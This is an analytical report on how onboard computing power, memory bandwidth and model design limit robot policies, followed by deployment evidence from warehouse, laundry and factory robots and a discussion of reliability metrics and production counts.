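Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each:

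10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this reckoning it is worth 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second.

Moravec placed machines and animals on the same scale of computing power. A million instructions per second were enough to track a white line, and 100 million to follow a road. Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle, had about 100 million, which Moravec compared to a housefly's power. He estimated that finding objects in clutter would take 10 billion, and predicted that computers fast enough for a humanlike robot would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

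The estimate had changed several times, as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. It was a trillion operations per second in 1974 and 10 trillion in the mid-1980s, a level that a $10,000 computer was predicted to reach by about 2020 or 2030. Scaling from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons then raised the estimate to 100 trillion. The predicted date hardly changed, because computing costs had started to fall faster.

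Moravec argued mainly from history that hardware determines the pace of progress. AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second from the 1950s until around 1990. They then sped up a hundredfold in a few years, and robots began to drive long distances. But other things also changed in those years, and the economist Robin Hanson questioned the mechanism. In their published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he asked whether the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer.

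### Robot computers from the 1970s to 2026

Many robot makers now use NVIDIA's Jetson boards. The figures below for the early machines are Moravec's. Most of the Jetson figures come from NVIDIA, including Maheshwari (2025), *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*. The early Jetson boards' rates come from the encyclopaedia article *Nvidia Jetson*, and several prices come from BDTI's *NVIDIA's Jetson TX2* and JetsonHacks (2022). Prices are for developer kits at launch, except the T4000's, which is the August 2026 price of the bare module.

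| Year | Computer | Billion operations per second | Number format | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Watts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Mainframe, not on board | 0.001 | Instructions | – | – | about $1 million |
| Mid-1990s | Workstation | 0.1 | Instructions | – | – | – |
| 2004 | Seegrid vehicle | about 1 | Instructions | – | – | – |
| 2014 | Jetson TK1 | 327 | 32-bit | – | 10 | $192 |
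| 2015 | Jetson TX1 | 1,024 | 16-bit | 25.6 | 10 | $599 |
| 2017 | Jetson TX2 | 1,333 | 16-bit | 58.4 | 7.5–15 | $599 |
| 2018 | AGX Xavier | 32,000 | 8-bit | 137 | 10–30 | $2,499 |
| 2022 | AGX Orin | 275,000 | 8-bit, sparse | 205 | 15–60 | $1,999 |
| 2025 | AGX Thor | 2,070,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 273 | 40–130 | $3,499 |
| 2026 | Jetson T4000 | 1,200,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 273 | 40–70 | $2,999 |

The number format changes down the table, and this inflates the growth. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second each time the numbers shrink by half. A "sparse" rating doubles the figure again, by counting multiplications that the chip can skip if developers have set half the model's weights to zero in a suitable pattern. Thor's rate for ordinary ("dense") 16-bit operations is 258 trillion per second, an eighth of the advertised figure. From the TX1 to Thor, the like-for-like growth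 is

(258 / 1.024)^(1/10) ≈ 1.74 per year

| What one counts, 2015 to 2025 | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak rate | 2,020× | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Dense 16-bit rate | 252× | 1.7× | 15 months |
| Dense 16-bit rate per dollar | 43× | 1.5× | 22 months |
| Dense 16-bit rate per watt | 19× | 1.3× | 28 months |
| Memory bandwidth | 11× | 1.3× | 35 months |

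Much of the like-for-like growth came from building larger boards that use more power and cost more. Ratings can also rise without new hardware. *NVIDIA® Jetson™ Orin Edge Devices*, a list from the reseller Spectra, rates the 8 GB Orin Nano module at 40 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA now rates it at 67 trillion after a software update that lets it run faster.

According to JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the Thor kit now costs $5,499 after a recent 57% increase, and the Orin kit costs $3,499 after a 75% increase. NVIDIA gave no reason, but Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that industry observers blame the cost and supply of memory chips.

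### How the forecast turned out

Moravec correctly forecast that robot hardware would reach his target of 100 trillion instructions per second in the 2020s. In 2025, each $1,000 spent on a Thor kit bought about 296 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 74 trillion 16-bit ones. After the price rise, $1,000 buys 188 trillion or 47 trillion. A low-precision multiplication does less than a general instruction, so nobody can say exactly when robots reached the target.

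Moravec's forecast of what robots would be able to do was much less accurate. By his estimate, Thor has far more processing power than a human brain. Yet in the RoboColosseum trials, robot models small enough to run on such a board succeeded on at most 13% of open tasks in any category. Even the $192 TK1 had more than 30 times the processing power that Moravec expected robots to need for finding objects in clutter, but a decade later manipulation was still mostly confined to laboratories.

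One reason is that the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Moravec's conversion assumes that planning a grasp takes about as much computation per cubic centimetre as detecting an edge. Another reason is memory, since Moravec expected a humanlike machine to need 100 million megabytes, about 800 times Thor's 128 GB. The hardware also does nothing without training, which Moravec allowed for when he told Hanson that intuitive intelligence requires "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Robot developers are still short of that knowledge. Moravec correctly predicted that large computers at the factory would process the training data and that each robot would receive a copy of the result.

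### Why large models run slowly on a robot

A chip can only multiply numbers that it has fetched from memory. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 GB, and the chip has to read all of it for every pass through the network. At Thor's 273 GB per second, that takes

6 / 273 = 0.022 seconds

so the model can make at most about 45 passes per second. On Orin the limit is 34, and on the TX2 it would have been fewer than 10. If a pass handles a single token, the arithmetic takes only about 0.02 milliseconds at Thor's peak 16-bit rate, and the processor spends nearly all of its time waiting for data.

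Processing camera images uses the chip more efficiently. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) model π0 with three images and a short instruction, 800 tokens in all. The network processes these tokens together, so it fetches each parameter once and uses it 800 times. Generating the movements is less efficient. π0's action expert has only 0.3 billion parameters but makes ten passes per plan, so it also moves 6 GB. Jiang and colleagues calculate that on Thor the action expert takes 26 milliseconds and the whole plan takes 53, or 19 plans per second. A model of the same design with 9.1 billion parameters would produce 3.9 plans per second, and one with 16.7 billion would produce 2.1.

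These are calculated limits. Carefully tuned software on a desktop graphics card reached 73–83% of the speed that the same method predicted.

Balance needs much faster control. Michael notes that a humanoid's motion controllers send hundreds to thousands of commands a second. At 1,000 a second, Thor has one millisecond per command, long enough to read 0.27 GB from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a network that runs once per command could therefore have at most about 137 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the 3-billion-parameter model. Even that size would be possible only if nothing else used the memory at the same time.

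Bandwidth has grown more slowly than any other quantity in the growth table, and far more slowly than the training compute of robot models, which rose about 4.5-fold a year until 2025. Developers who put all their extra training compute into larger models would soon be unable to run them on the robot. Waymo found that the best driving models are relatively small, which suggests that some robots may not need larger models.

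### Two speeds, planning ahead and compression

A common remedy is to run two networks at different speeds, as the humanoid maker Figure does in Helix, announced in 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. A second network, with 80 million parameters, uses that interpretation and the latest images to produce commands 200 times a second. At two bytes per parameter, running the large model requires reading up to 126 GB per second from memory, and running the small one requires 32 GB per second. Running the large model 200 times a second would require 2,800 GB per second, about ten times Thor's memory bandwidth.

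The gain depends on how small the fast part is. Jiang and colleagues calculate that if π0's language model ran only five times a second on Thor, the other parts could produce 27.8 plans a second instead of 19. The improvement is modest because encoding the images and making ten passes through the action expert still take 32 milliseconds. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) instead uses a single model, designed for drones, and prioritizes some of its outputs over others. On an AGX Orin, the model produces a steering command in 51 milliseconds. It less often describes the scene in words, which takes about 150 milliseconds.

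Another remedy is to plan many movements at once, as π0 does with its 50 commands. A longer plan adds little computing time, because the chip reads the same parameters whatever the plan's length. Jiang and colleagues calculate that planning 250 movements instead of 50 takes only 11% longer on a data-centre chip. But the later movements are based on old images. A part on a conveyor moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, and further while the arm works through the plan. Gao and colleagues point out that the robot then needs a rule for when new images should override a plan already under way.

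Compression reduces how much the chip has to read. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 shrinks the 3-billion-parameter model to 1.5 GB and raises its limit on Thor to about 180 passes per second. Developers can also prune a model, removing the parts that matter least. In *SPAR* (2026), heavy pruning cut π0.5's time per plan on an AGX Orin from 295 to 149 milliseconds and its memory use from 7.1 to 2.6 GB. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) reports that pruning breaks vision-language-action models but that developers can restore them.

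### Running the model somewhere else

A robot can also send its images to a larger computer and receive movements back. For π0 on NVIDIA's B100, a data-centre chip with about 30 times Thor's memory bandwidth, Jiang and colleagues calculate these delays:

| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Thor) | None | 53 ms |
| Nearby server | Wired, 10 gigabit | 3 ms |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
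| Nearby server | 5G | 28 ms |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73 ms |
| Distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

With a good connection, the remote model is faster than the one on board, and it could be much larger. A B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter version nearly ten times a second, while Thor couldn't hold it in memory at two bytes per parameter. Splitting the model, with the server interpreting the images and the robot producing the movements, works badly because sending the server's intermediate results over the network takes 44 milliseconds on Wi-Fi 7 and 258 on 5G.

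The calculation assumes a steady connection. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives patchy wireless coverage and the privacy of camera images as reasons to keep the model on the robot. A humanoid that loses its connection in mid-stride still has to stay upright, so its balance control needs to run on board.

### Measured speeds

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open vision-language-action models on Thor, each with the same two camera images and no optional speed-ups. One model has two ways of producing movements, so they tested 19 set-ups. The time per plan ranged from 77 milliseconds for X-VLA to 6.3 seconds for VLA-0. Only 10 of the 19 set-ups reached 20 movements per second, the control rate of the LIBERO simulator.

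Model size explained 9% of the variation. VLA-0, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, with 3.1 billion, because it outputs its movements as 208 tokens, one after another. The bandwidth calculation predicts this well. Reading 7.5 GB takes 27 milliseconds, so doing it 208 times takes 5.7 seconds.

Software also made a large difference, though a smaller one than the choice of model. π0.5 took 318 milliseconds with plain software and 44 with a specialised program and 4-bit parameters, about a sevenfold gain. *SPAR* and *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) also timed it, the latter on both generations of board:

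| Model | Board | Set-up | Time per plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Orin | Unpruned | 310 ms | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
| π0.5 | Orin | Unpruned | 295 ms | *SPAR* |
| π0.5 | Thor | Plain software | 318 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Thor | Unpruned | 127 ms | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
| π0.5 | Thor | Specialised, 4-bit | 44 ms | Xu and colleagues |
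| GR00T N1.7 | Thor | Plain software | 119 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | Thor | Specialised, 4-bit | 46 ms | Xu and colleagues |

The tests used somewhat different inputs, but an older board with good software evidently can match a newer one with plain software. The two measurements from the same paper give the fairest comparison of the boards, and in them Thor is 2.4 times as fast as Orin. In NVIDIA's own 2025 test, reported by Maheshwari, Thor was 2.7 times as fast with GR00T N1.5. NVIDIA advertises 7.5 times the compute, but that figure compares 4-bit operations on Thor with 8-bit operations on Orin. At 8 bits on both boards, Thor has 3.8 times the compute, and its memory bandwidth is 1.3 times Orin's. Projecting robot speeds from the advertised ratings would have overestimated this gain about threefold.

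The 4-bit version of a policy also produces slightly different movements. Xu and colleagues compared the movements of 8-bit and 4-bit versions with those of the 16-bit version, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical direction. The 8-bit versions scored at least 0.998 and the 4-bit versions at least 0.93. They don't report whether these differences make the robot complete fewer tasks.

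Speeding up a model makes other delays matter more. Preparing the images and text on Thor's ordinary processor took 12% of GR00T N1.7's time at first and 39% after the other steps were sped up. A third of that was spent waking idle processor cores. Xu and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limited only the steps that handle few tokens, such as producing movements, and that software limited the others. They also tested an AMD computer with 94% of Thor's bandwidth. It took about twice as long as Thor at first, but 5.7 to 7.8 times as long once both had their best available software, because the specialised programs run only on NVIDIA's board.

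### Does more onboard compute make a robot more capable?

A faster computer lets a given policy produce the same movements sooner, but it doesn't change what the policy has learned. Any benefit therefore has to come from a shorter delay, more frequent planning or room for a larger model.

Neither of the two large speed studies measured whether shorter delays make robots succeed more often. Xu and colleagues timed models without running tasks. Jiang and colleagues assumed that every model was accurate enough and left the effect of outdated images on success to future research. Delay probably matters a lot when catching a slipping cup but very little when folding a towel, which stays where it is while the robot computes.

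Planning more often, which a faster computer makes easier, can even hurt performance. In the LIBERO tests described earlier, X-VLA did much worse when it planned again after five movements than when it waited for 25.

The evidence for larger models is better but indirect. The largest backbone in *ScaleVLA* performed best in simulated kitchens, but it also differed from the others in design. Its 552 billion parameters would take up 276 GB even at four bits each. That is more than twice Thor's memory, so the result supports running models off the robot more than it supports using a faster board.

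Some companies are moving to smaller computers. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026) reports that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by 15 GB, which let them replace 64 GB Orin modules with 32 GB ones. Their robots now have less onboard compute but can presumably still do the same work, although a chart of robot ability against processing power would show the change as a step backwards.

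Researchers could test the effect of delay directly and simply by running one policy on one robot, adding artificial delays of 50, 100 and 300 milliseconds, and comparing success rates on tasks with still and moving objects. Detecting a ten-percentage-point drop would take several hundred attempts at each delay. Until someone runs this test, forecasters can treat onboard compute as a limit on which models a robot can run, but they have no measured curve for predicting success rates from it.

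### The cost in battery life

Thor draws 130 watts at full power, which shortens the time a robot can run on one charge. Suppose a robot has a 2 kWh battery, and its motors and sensors draw 500 watts on average. It would run for four hours without the computer, about three hours and 40 minutes with Thor at its 40-watt minimum, and about three hours and ten minutes with Thor at full power. The proportion lost depends on how hard the motors work, so it is hard to work out the computer's effect from a commercial robot's battery life alone.

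Desktop hardware is faster but uses more energy. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates a minimum delay of 340 milliseconds for its model on Thor and 108 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that draws up to 575 watts. At full power, each plan would take about 44 joules on Thor and 62 on the card. If the hypothetical robot ran the card continuously, its battery would last less than two hours.

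NVIDIA's next boards partly avoid the trade-off. The T3000, due in early 2027, has the same memory bandwidth as Thor but 42% of its advertised peak rate, and draws up to 70 watts, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA launches Jetson Thor T3000 and T2000 for humanoid robots*. 凤凰网科技 reports that the T3000 matches Thor's speed on language, vision-language and vision-language-action models. If tests confirm this, robots could run the same models at the same speed on about half the power, but a chart of advertised operations per second would show their computers getting slower.

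## Evidence from robots at work

A laboratory test can show that a robot can do a task, but a customer needs the robot to do it all day. Some robots now work in warehouses, laundries and factories, and their records can cover far more attempts than a laboratory could run. However, companies produce most of these records, and they count failures and human help differently.

### Epoch AI's ratings of 14 tasks

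In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated how well autonomous robots could do 14 tasks. They judged each task by the best robot of any shape, leaving out robots that follow a script or have a person steering them. They assigned each task one of five levels based on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects.

| Level | What robots have achieved | Tasks |
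|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
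| Pilot | Real-world use in a limited area or role | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

The ratings are judgements based on demonstrations, papers, deployments and interviews, and they depend on how strictly Rivière and Denain defined each task. Cooking is at the lowest level partly because they required the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had tried.

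Speed was an obstacle in few tasks. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot working 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's speed can do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Cost matters more in homes. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit, but they put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000.

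Later events have strengthened the evidence for two tasks, but neither has clearly moved to another level. Figure's humanoids sorted packages for 200 hours in May 2026. A pilot rating requires real-world use, however, and Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) reports that the company named no customer site. In a Korean factory, a robot inserted flexible cables on a live production line, but it worked on an open table, and the rated task requires reaching inside a cramped PC case.

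### Why navigation is ahead of manipulation

All three navigation tasks had reached real-world use, compared with one of the 11 manipulation tasks. Rivière and Denain explain this mainly by tolerance for error. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without consequence, but a gripper 10 centimetres off will miss a glass. A navigating robot also has no contact forces to manage, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably.

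Contact is difficult for robots because touching an object can move, bend or break it. Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics told The Robot Report that force sensing is "one of the big limitations in our field right now". Robots can still do some precise work without it. The designer of the Robot Olympics told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robot did both with only cameras. Its average success rate across the challenges was only about half.

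Navigation robots have limits too. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport, but they may follow predetermined routes. Delivery robots work only in small zones and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

### Why so few demonstrations become products

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. A company can fine-tune a robot on one lock and film it turning the key, but a customer will have a different lock. If the lock never changed, a purpose-built machine would work better. A robot trained for a single task therefore has a market mostly where the task stays the same but the objects vary. Warehouses are like this, and their owners can also arrange the building to suit the robot.

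Homes lack this stability because people buy new pans and move the furniture. The best evidence of transfer in homes comes from Physical Intelligence. Its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Its π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms it had not seen before, though often not on the first try. Other variations, such as loading a nearly full dishwasher, remain untested.

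### DYNA's napkins and towels

In 2025, the California company Dyna Robotics used its DYNA-1 model to run two fixed arms for 24 hours. The arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and placed it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports more than 850 napkins, a 99.4% success rate and 60% of human speed. SiliconANGLE (2025) calls the run an internal test and puts the total at more than 700. Dyna did the counting itself, and stated in its announcement on RoboticsTomorrow (2025) that nobody intervened.

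A 99.4% success rate on 850 napkins means about five failures. Since nobody stepped in, the company evidently counted failed napkins separately from interventions. The Wilson interval is 98.6–99.7%, but all the attempts came from one session with one kind of item, so the result might not hold in another laundry.

The speed comparison is harder to interpret. The robot averaged 35 napkins an hour, so if that was 60% of human output, the person folded only about one a minute, which seems slow. The 60% may instead refer to the speed of individual folds, without the pauses between them.

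DYNA's commercial work is stronger evidence. Rivière and Denain report that its system at Monster Laundry folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. heise online reports that the company's robots in hotels and laundries run for up to 16 hours a day. A single station on that schedule would need to have folded about 140 towels an hour, four times the napkin rate, so the company may have used several. Without the number of robot-hours, we can't tell from the total how fast each robot worked or how often it failed. The items were also uniform, which is one reason Rivière and Denain kept laundry at the "validated in the lab" level.

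### Figure's package sorting

Rivière and Denain based their package rating on a one-hour uncut video of a Figure humanoid turning packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, which describes the sorting system, reports 4.05 seconds per package and correctly oriented labels about 95% of the time. These two results come from different versions of the model. The version with 94.4% accuracy took 4.31 seconds per package, while Figure says only that the faster version's accuracy stayed above 92%. Figure measured these results itself and does not report how often humans intervened.

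Rivière and Denain judged the robot about four times slower than an average worker, which at the robot's 4.05 seconds per package would mean that the worker handled about one every second. A later contest suggests a smaller gap. Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run* reports that an intern beat a robot by only a few hundred packages over ten hours, when the robots were taking 2.6 to 2.83 seconds per package. Compared with the intern, the earlier robot was about one and a half times slower. This baseline was measured, but it is weak because it comes from one person on one shift.

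Figure's May 2026 run began as a livestreamed eight-hour test. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours and 50,000 after nearly 40. Particle.news gives the company's final count as about 250,000 packages in 200 hours, with three robots taking turns and no reported hardware failures. But Machine Herald notes that Figure did not report in detail how many packages the robots misplaced. If 5% of the labels still faced the wrong way, about 12,500 packages would have been misplaced without counting as system failures.

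### Amazon's Vulcan

Vulcan is a family of fixed robot arms that pick items from fabric shelves or stow them there. Amazon says the robots can handle about 75% of the item types in its warehouses and ask a person to take over when they can't move an item. Leonida (2025), in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*, reports that a trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six robots to 30.

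Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, give a much more detailed account of the stowing robot than DYNA or Figure have given of theirs. Human observers at a working warehouse labelled 100,000 consecutive recent attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Unproductive: robot kept the item for another try | 9.3% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.8% |
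| Damage | 0.2% |
| Other defects, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

The robot succeeded 90.7% of the time when the item fitted into free space and 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. One person still checked the incoming items, removed unsuitable ones such as liquids, and fed three robots.

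These results are hard to reconcile with the production rating, which requires more than 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain base their reliability figure on interviews with roboticists, who put warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Even excluding unproductive attempts, which waste only time, the stowing robot succeeded 94.7% of the time. The robot may have improved since, and the interviews covered other warehouse machines. The published evidence on the stowing robot supports its economic value better than it supports 99% reliability.

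### A motor production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot at a factory of the Korean company Neuromeka. The robot inserted three flexible cables into each electric motor and soldered them, a job that people had done by hand. In five hours and ten minutes it made 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 insertion-and-solder operations. In both failures, the robot registered a cable as fully in place before it was.

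The paper's summary gives 99.4% as the pass rate for products, but this is the rate per operation. If the two failures were on different motors, 98.1% of the 108 motors were good. Kim and colleagues report 159 seconds per motor for the robot and 141 for experienced workers, but the robot's figure excludes its pauses when people came close. Over the whole run, the robot averaged 172 seconds per motor. Korean workers take a ten-minute break every hour, so a person would make about 21 motors an hour, almost exactly as many as the robot.

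The holes left a clearance of only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, much tighter than in the simulated peg tasks that seemed to require enormous datasets, yet the team used less than 20 minutes of recordings per task. They used learning only for the parts of the job that varied and scripted the rest. A separate network located the holes, and a force sensor under the motor detected stuck cables so that the robot could pull back and retry. Careful engineering evidently greatly reduced the amount of data needed, though the result applies to one workstation, which a person still had to load and unload every 12 to 15 minutes.

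### Measures that could form a trend

Success rates become less informative as they approach 100%, but the time between failures can keep growing:

mean time between failures = operating time / number of failures

If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is e^(−t / mean time between failures). A robot that fails every eight hours on average will get through an eight-hour shift without a failure 37% of the time. For vehicles, miles can replace hours. If a robot completes a test without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its mean time between failures is at least a third of the length of the test.

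*Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, applies a similar measure to one-hour runs in which a humanoid repeats a logistics task. The table compares its results with figures calculated from the other records:

| Robot | Output per hour | Event counted | Mean time between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on the humanoid | 19 tasks | Timeout or emergency stop | 46 seconds |
| Habilis-β on the humanoid | 124 tasks | Timeout or emergency stop | 137 seconds |
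| Amazon's stowing robot | 224 items | Dropped or damaged item | about 6 minutes |
| Neuromeka's soldering robot | 21 motors | Failed operation | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| DYNA's napkin folder | 29–35 napkins | Human intervention | None in 24 hours, so at least 8 hours |
| Figure's sorting line | 1,250 packages | Reported hardware failure | None in 200 hours, so at least 67 hours |

The Amazon figure assumes that the robot dropped and damaged items at the same rate in March 2025 as in the labelled attempts. Amazon's robot does commercial work with a much wider range of objects than DYNA's napkin folder, but it looks far less reliable. This is mainly because Amazon's observers recorded every dropped item, while DYNA counted only the times a person had to step in.

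Papers that count interventions can define them differently. *Habilis-β* counts one whenever a robot exceeds the time limit for a task. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) counts dangerous collisions, repeated movements without progress, and scenes the robot can't recover from. A slow robot that was still making progress could therefore need an intervention under the first definition but not the second.

The time between interventions can also understate progress if a robot gets faster. Habilis-β ran about three times as long between interventions as π0.5, but it also completed more than six times as many tasks. It therefore needed about 0.2 interventions per completed task, compared with 4.1 for π0.5, roughly a twentyfold improvement. Arkhangelskiy adds that a longer time limit for each attempt raises the mean time between failures and lowers the measured output per hour.

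Robots' output relative to a person's is easier to trace back over time. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in the 2015 contest handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could handle about 400 an hour. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) gives about 100 an hour for the next winner. Robots thus went from 8% of a person's rate to 25%, and Amazon's stowing robot reached 92% in 2025. However, people are also slower at stowing items into crowded shelves. The 2025 robot's 224 items an hour would be 56% of the contest's human baseline of 400.

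In laundry folding, by contrast, most of the progress since 2022 seems to have been in running for longer and failing less often, which a chart of speed alone would not show. Michigan Public (2022) reports that a research system called SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, up from three to six for earlier robots. DYNA's later model folds about 40 shirts an hour, though the garments and tests differ.

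### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, uses a scale that could in principle cover many kinds of work. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes half the time. METR fits this relation to test results:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(horizon / task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In METR's software tests, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

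In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that time horizons for software and reasoning tasks were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in five years, compared with about a thousandfold if it doubles every six months.

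The driving estimate required a different method, because driving has no set of separate tasks that people and AI systems both attempt. METR used the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving and the person takes over. The data came from surveys and tracking apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted them to time at 30 and 60 miles an hour. It then calculated

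50% horizon = ln 2 × mean time between disengagements

The factor ln 2, about 0.69, follows from a constant failure rate. If disengagements are 100 minutes apart on average, half of all 69-minute drives will have none.

The two methods give different predictions for longer tasks. For a task four times as long as the horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 6% chance of success, while the software formula with β = 0.6 implies 23%. A one-hour driving horizon therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a one-hour software horizon. Growth rates are easier to compare, but METR warns that drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work. If drivers come to trust it on harder roads, disengagements could become more frequent even as the software improves.

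The Tesla data may also understate how well the best self-driving cars perform. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but could not include it, because the company doesn't publish the data this method needs. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, well before its cars earned significant revenue, and METR could not tell how to interpret those claims.

Manipulation still has no established time-horizon trend. METR gathered scores for RLBench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, but left manipulation out of its main findings. In a later post, METR estimated that the AI model Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, but it gave no method. That estimate is consistent with Understanding AI's observation that the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most.

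A manipulation horizon may not be meaningful, because the method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for robots. Turning a key takes a person a few seconds but is hard for a robot, while folding a hundred identical towels takes much longer and mainly tests endurance. DYNA's 24-hour run was a short task repeated hundreds of times, so it doesn't amount to a 24-hour horizon.

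### Rare failures and selective reporting

Large field records reveal failures that ordinary trials miss. Amazon's stowing robot damaged something in 244 of 100,000 attempts. At that rate, a laboratory test of 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of showing no damage. Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year. If robots did all of this work with the same damage rate, they would damage something in about 34 million attempts a year.

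Engineers can also use the record to find what to fix. Hudson and colleagues found that 14% of the damage came from the robot bending books while inserting them, and 19% of the drops came from its failure to pull elastic bands clear of the shelf. In a separate experiment, they randomly assigned 922 shelf units to two planning methods, and the better one raised output from 308 to 326 items an hour.

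However, companies choose which records outsiders see. A robot that needs help every eight hours on average has a 5% chance of getting through 24 hours without help, so a company that tried 20 times could expect to get one perfect run that it could publish. Figure reduced this problem by showing its run live, but it still chose the task, the packages and the site.

A company can also leave human help out of its main figure. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but Rivière and Denain note that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Forecasters who counted only robots or hours in service would treat that work as autonomous. Unsuccessful pilots are even harder to find, because a company has little reason to announce that a customer returned its robots. To estimate how often deployments succeed, forecasters would need a list of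 every site where a company installed robots, with the hours worked and the human help at each.

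## How many robots are made

Companies seldom publish full lists of where their robots work, but they and their trade associations do count the robots. Some counts cover robots built, while others cover robots shipped or sold. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. At the end of the year, customers had not yet accepted some of the shipped robots.

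| Count | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Robots finished in a period | 5,716 Unitree humanoids in 2025 |
| Shipments | Robots that left the maker | 5,511 Unitree humanoids in 2025 |
| Sales | Robots booked as revenue | 5,215 Unitree humanoids in 2025 |
| Installations | Robots put in place at customers' sites | Over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 |
| Operational stock | Robots estimated to be in use at a given date | About 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025 |
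| Nameplate capacity | Yearly output a factory is designed or announced to reach | Over 6,000 UBTECH robots at the end of 2025 |

Unitree's production was only 10% higher than its sales, so confusing the two would cause a small error. Confusing capacity with output can cause a much larger one, because UBTECH had capacity to make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year by the end of 2025 but sold 1,079 that year.

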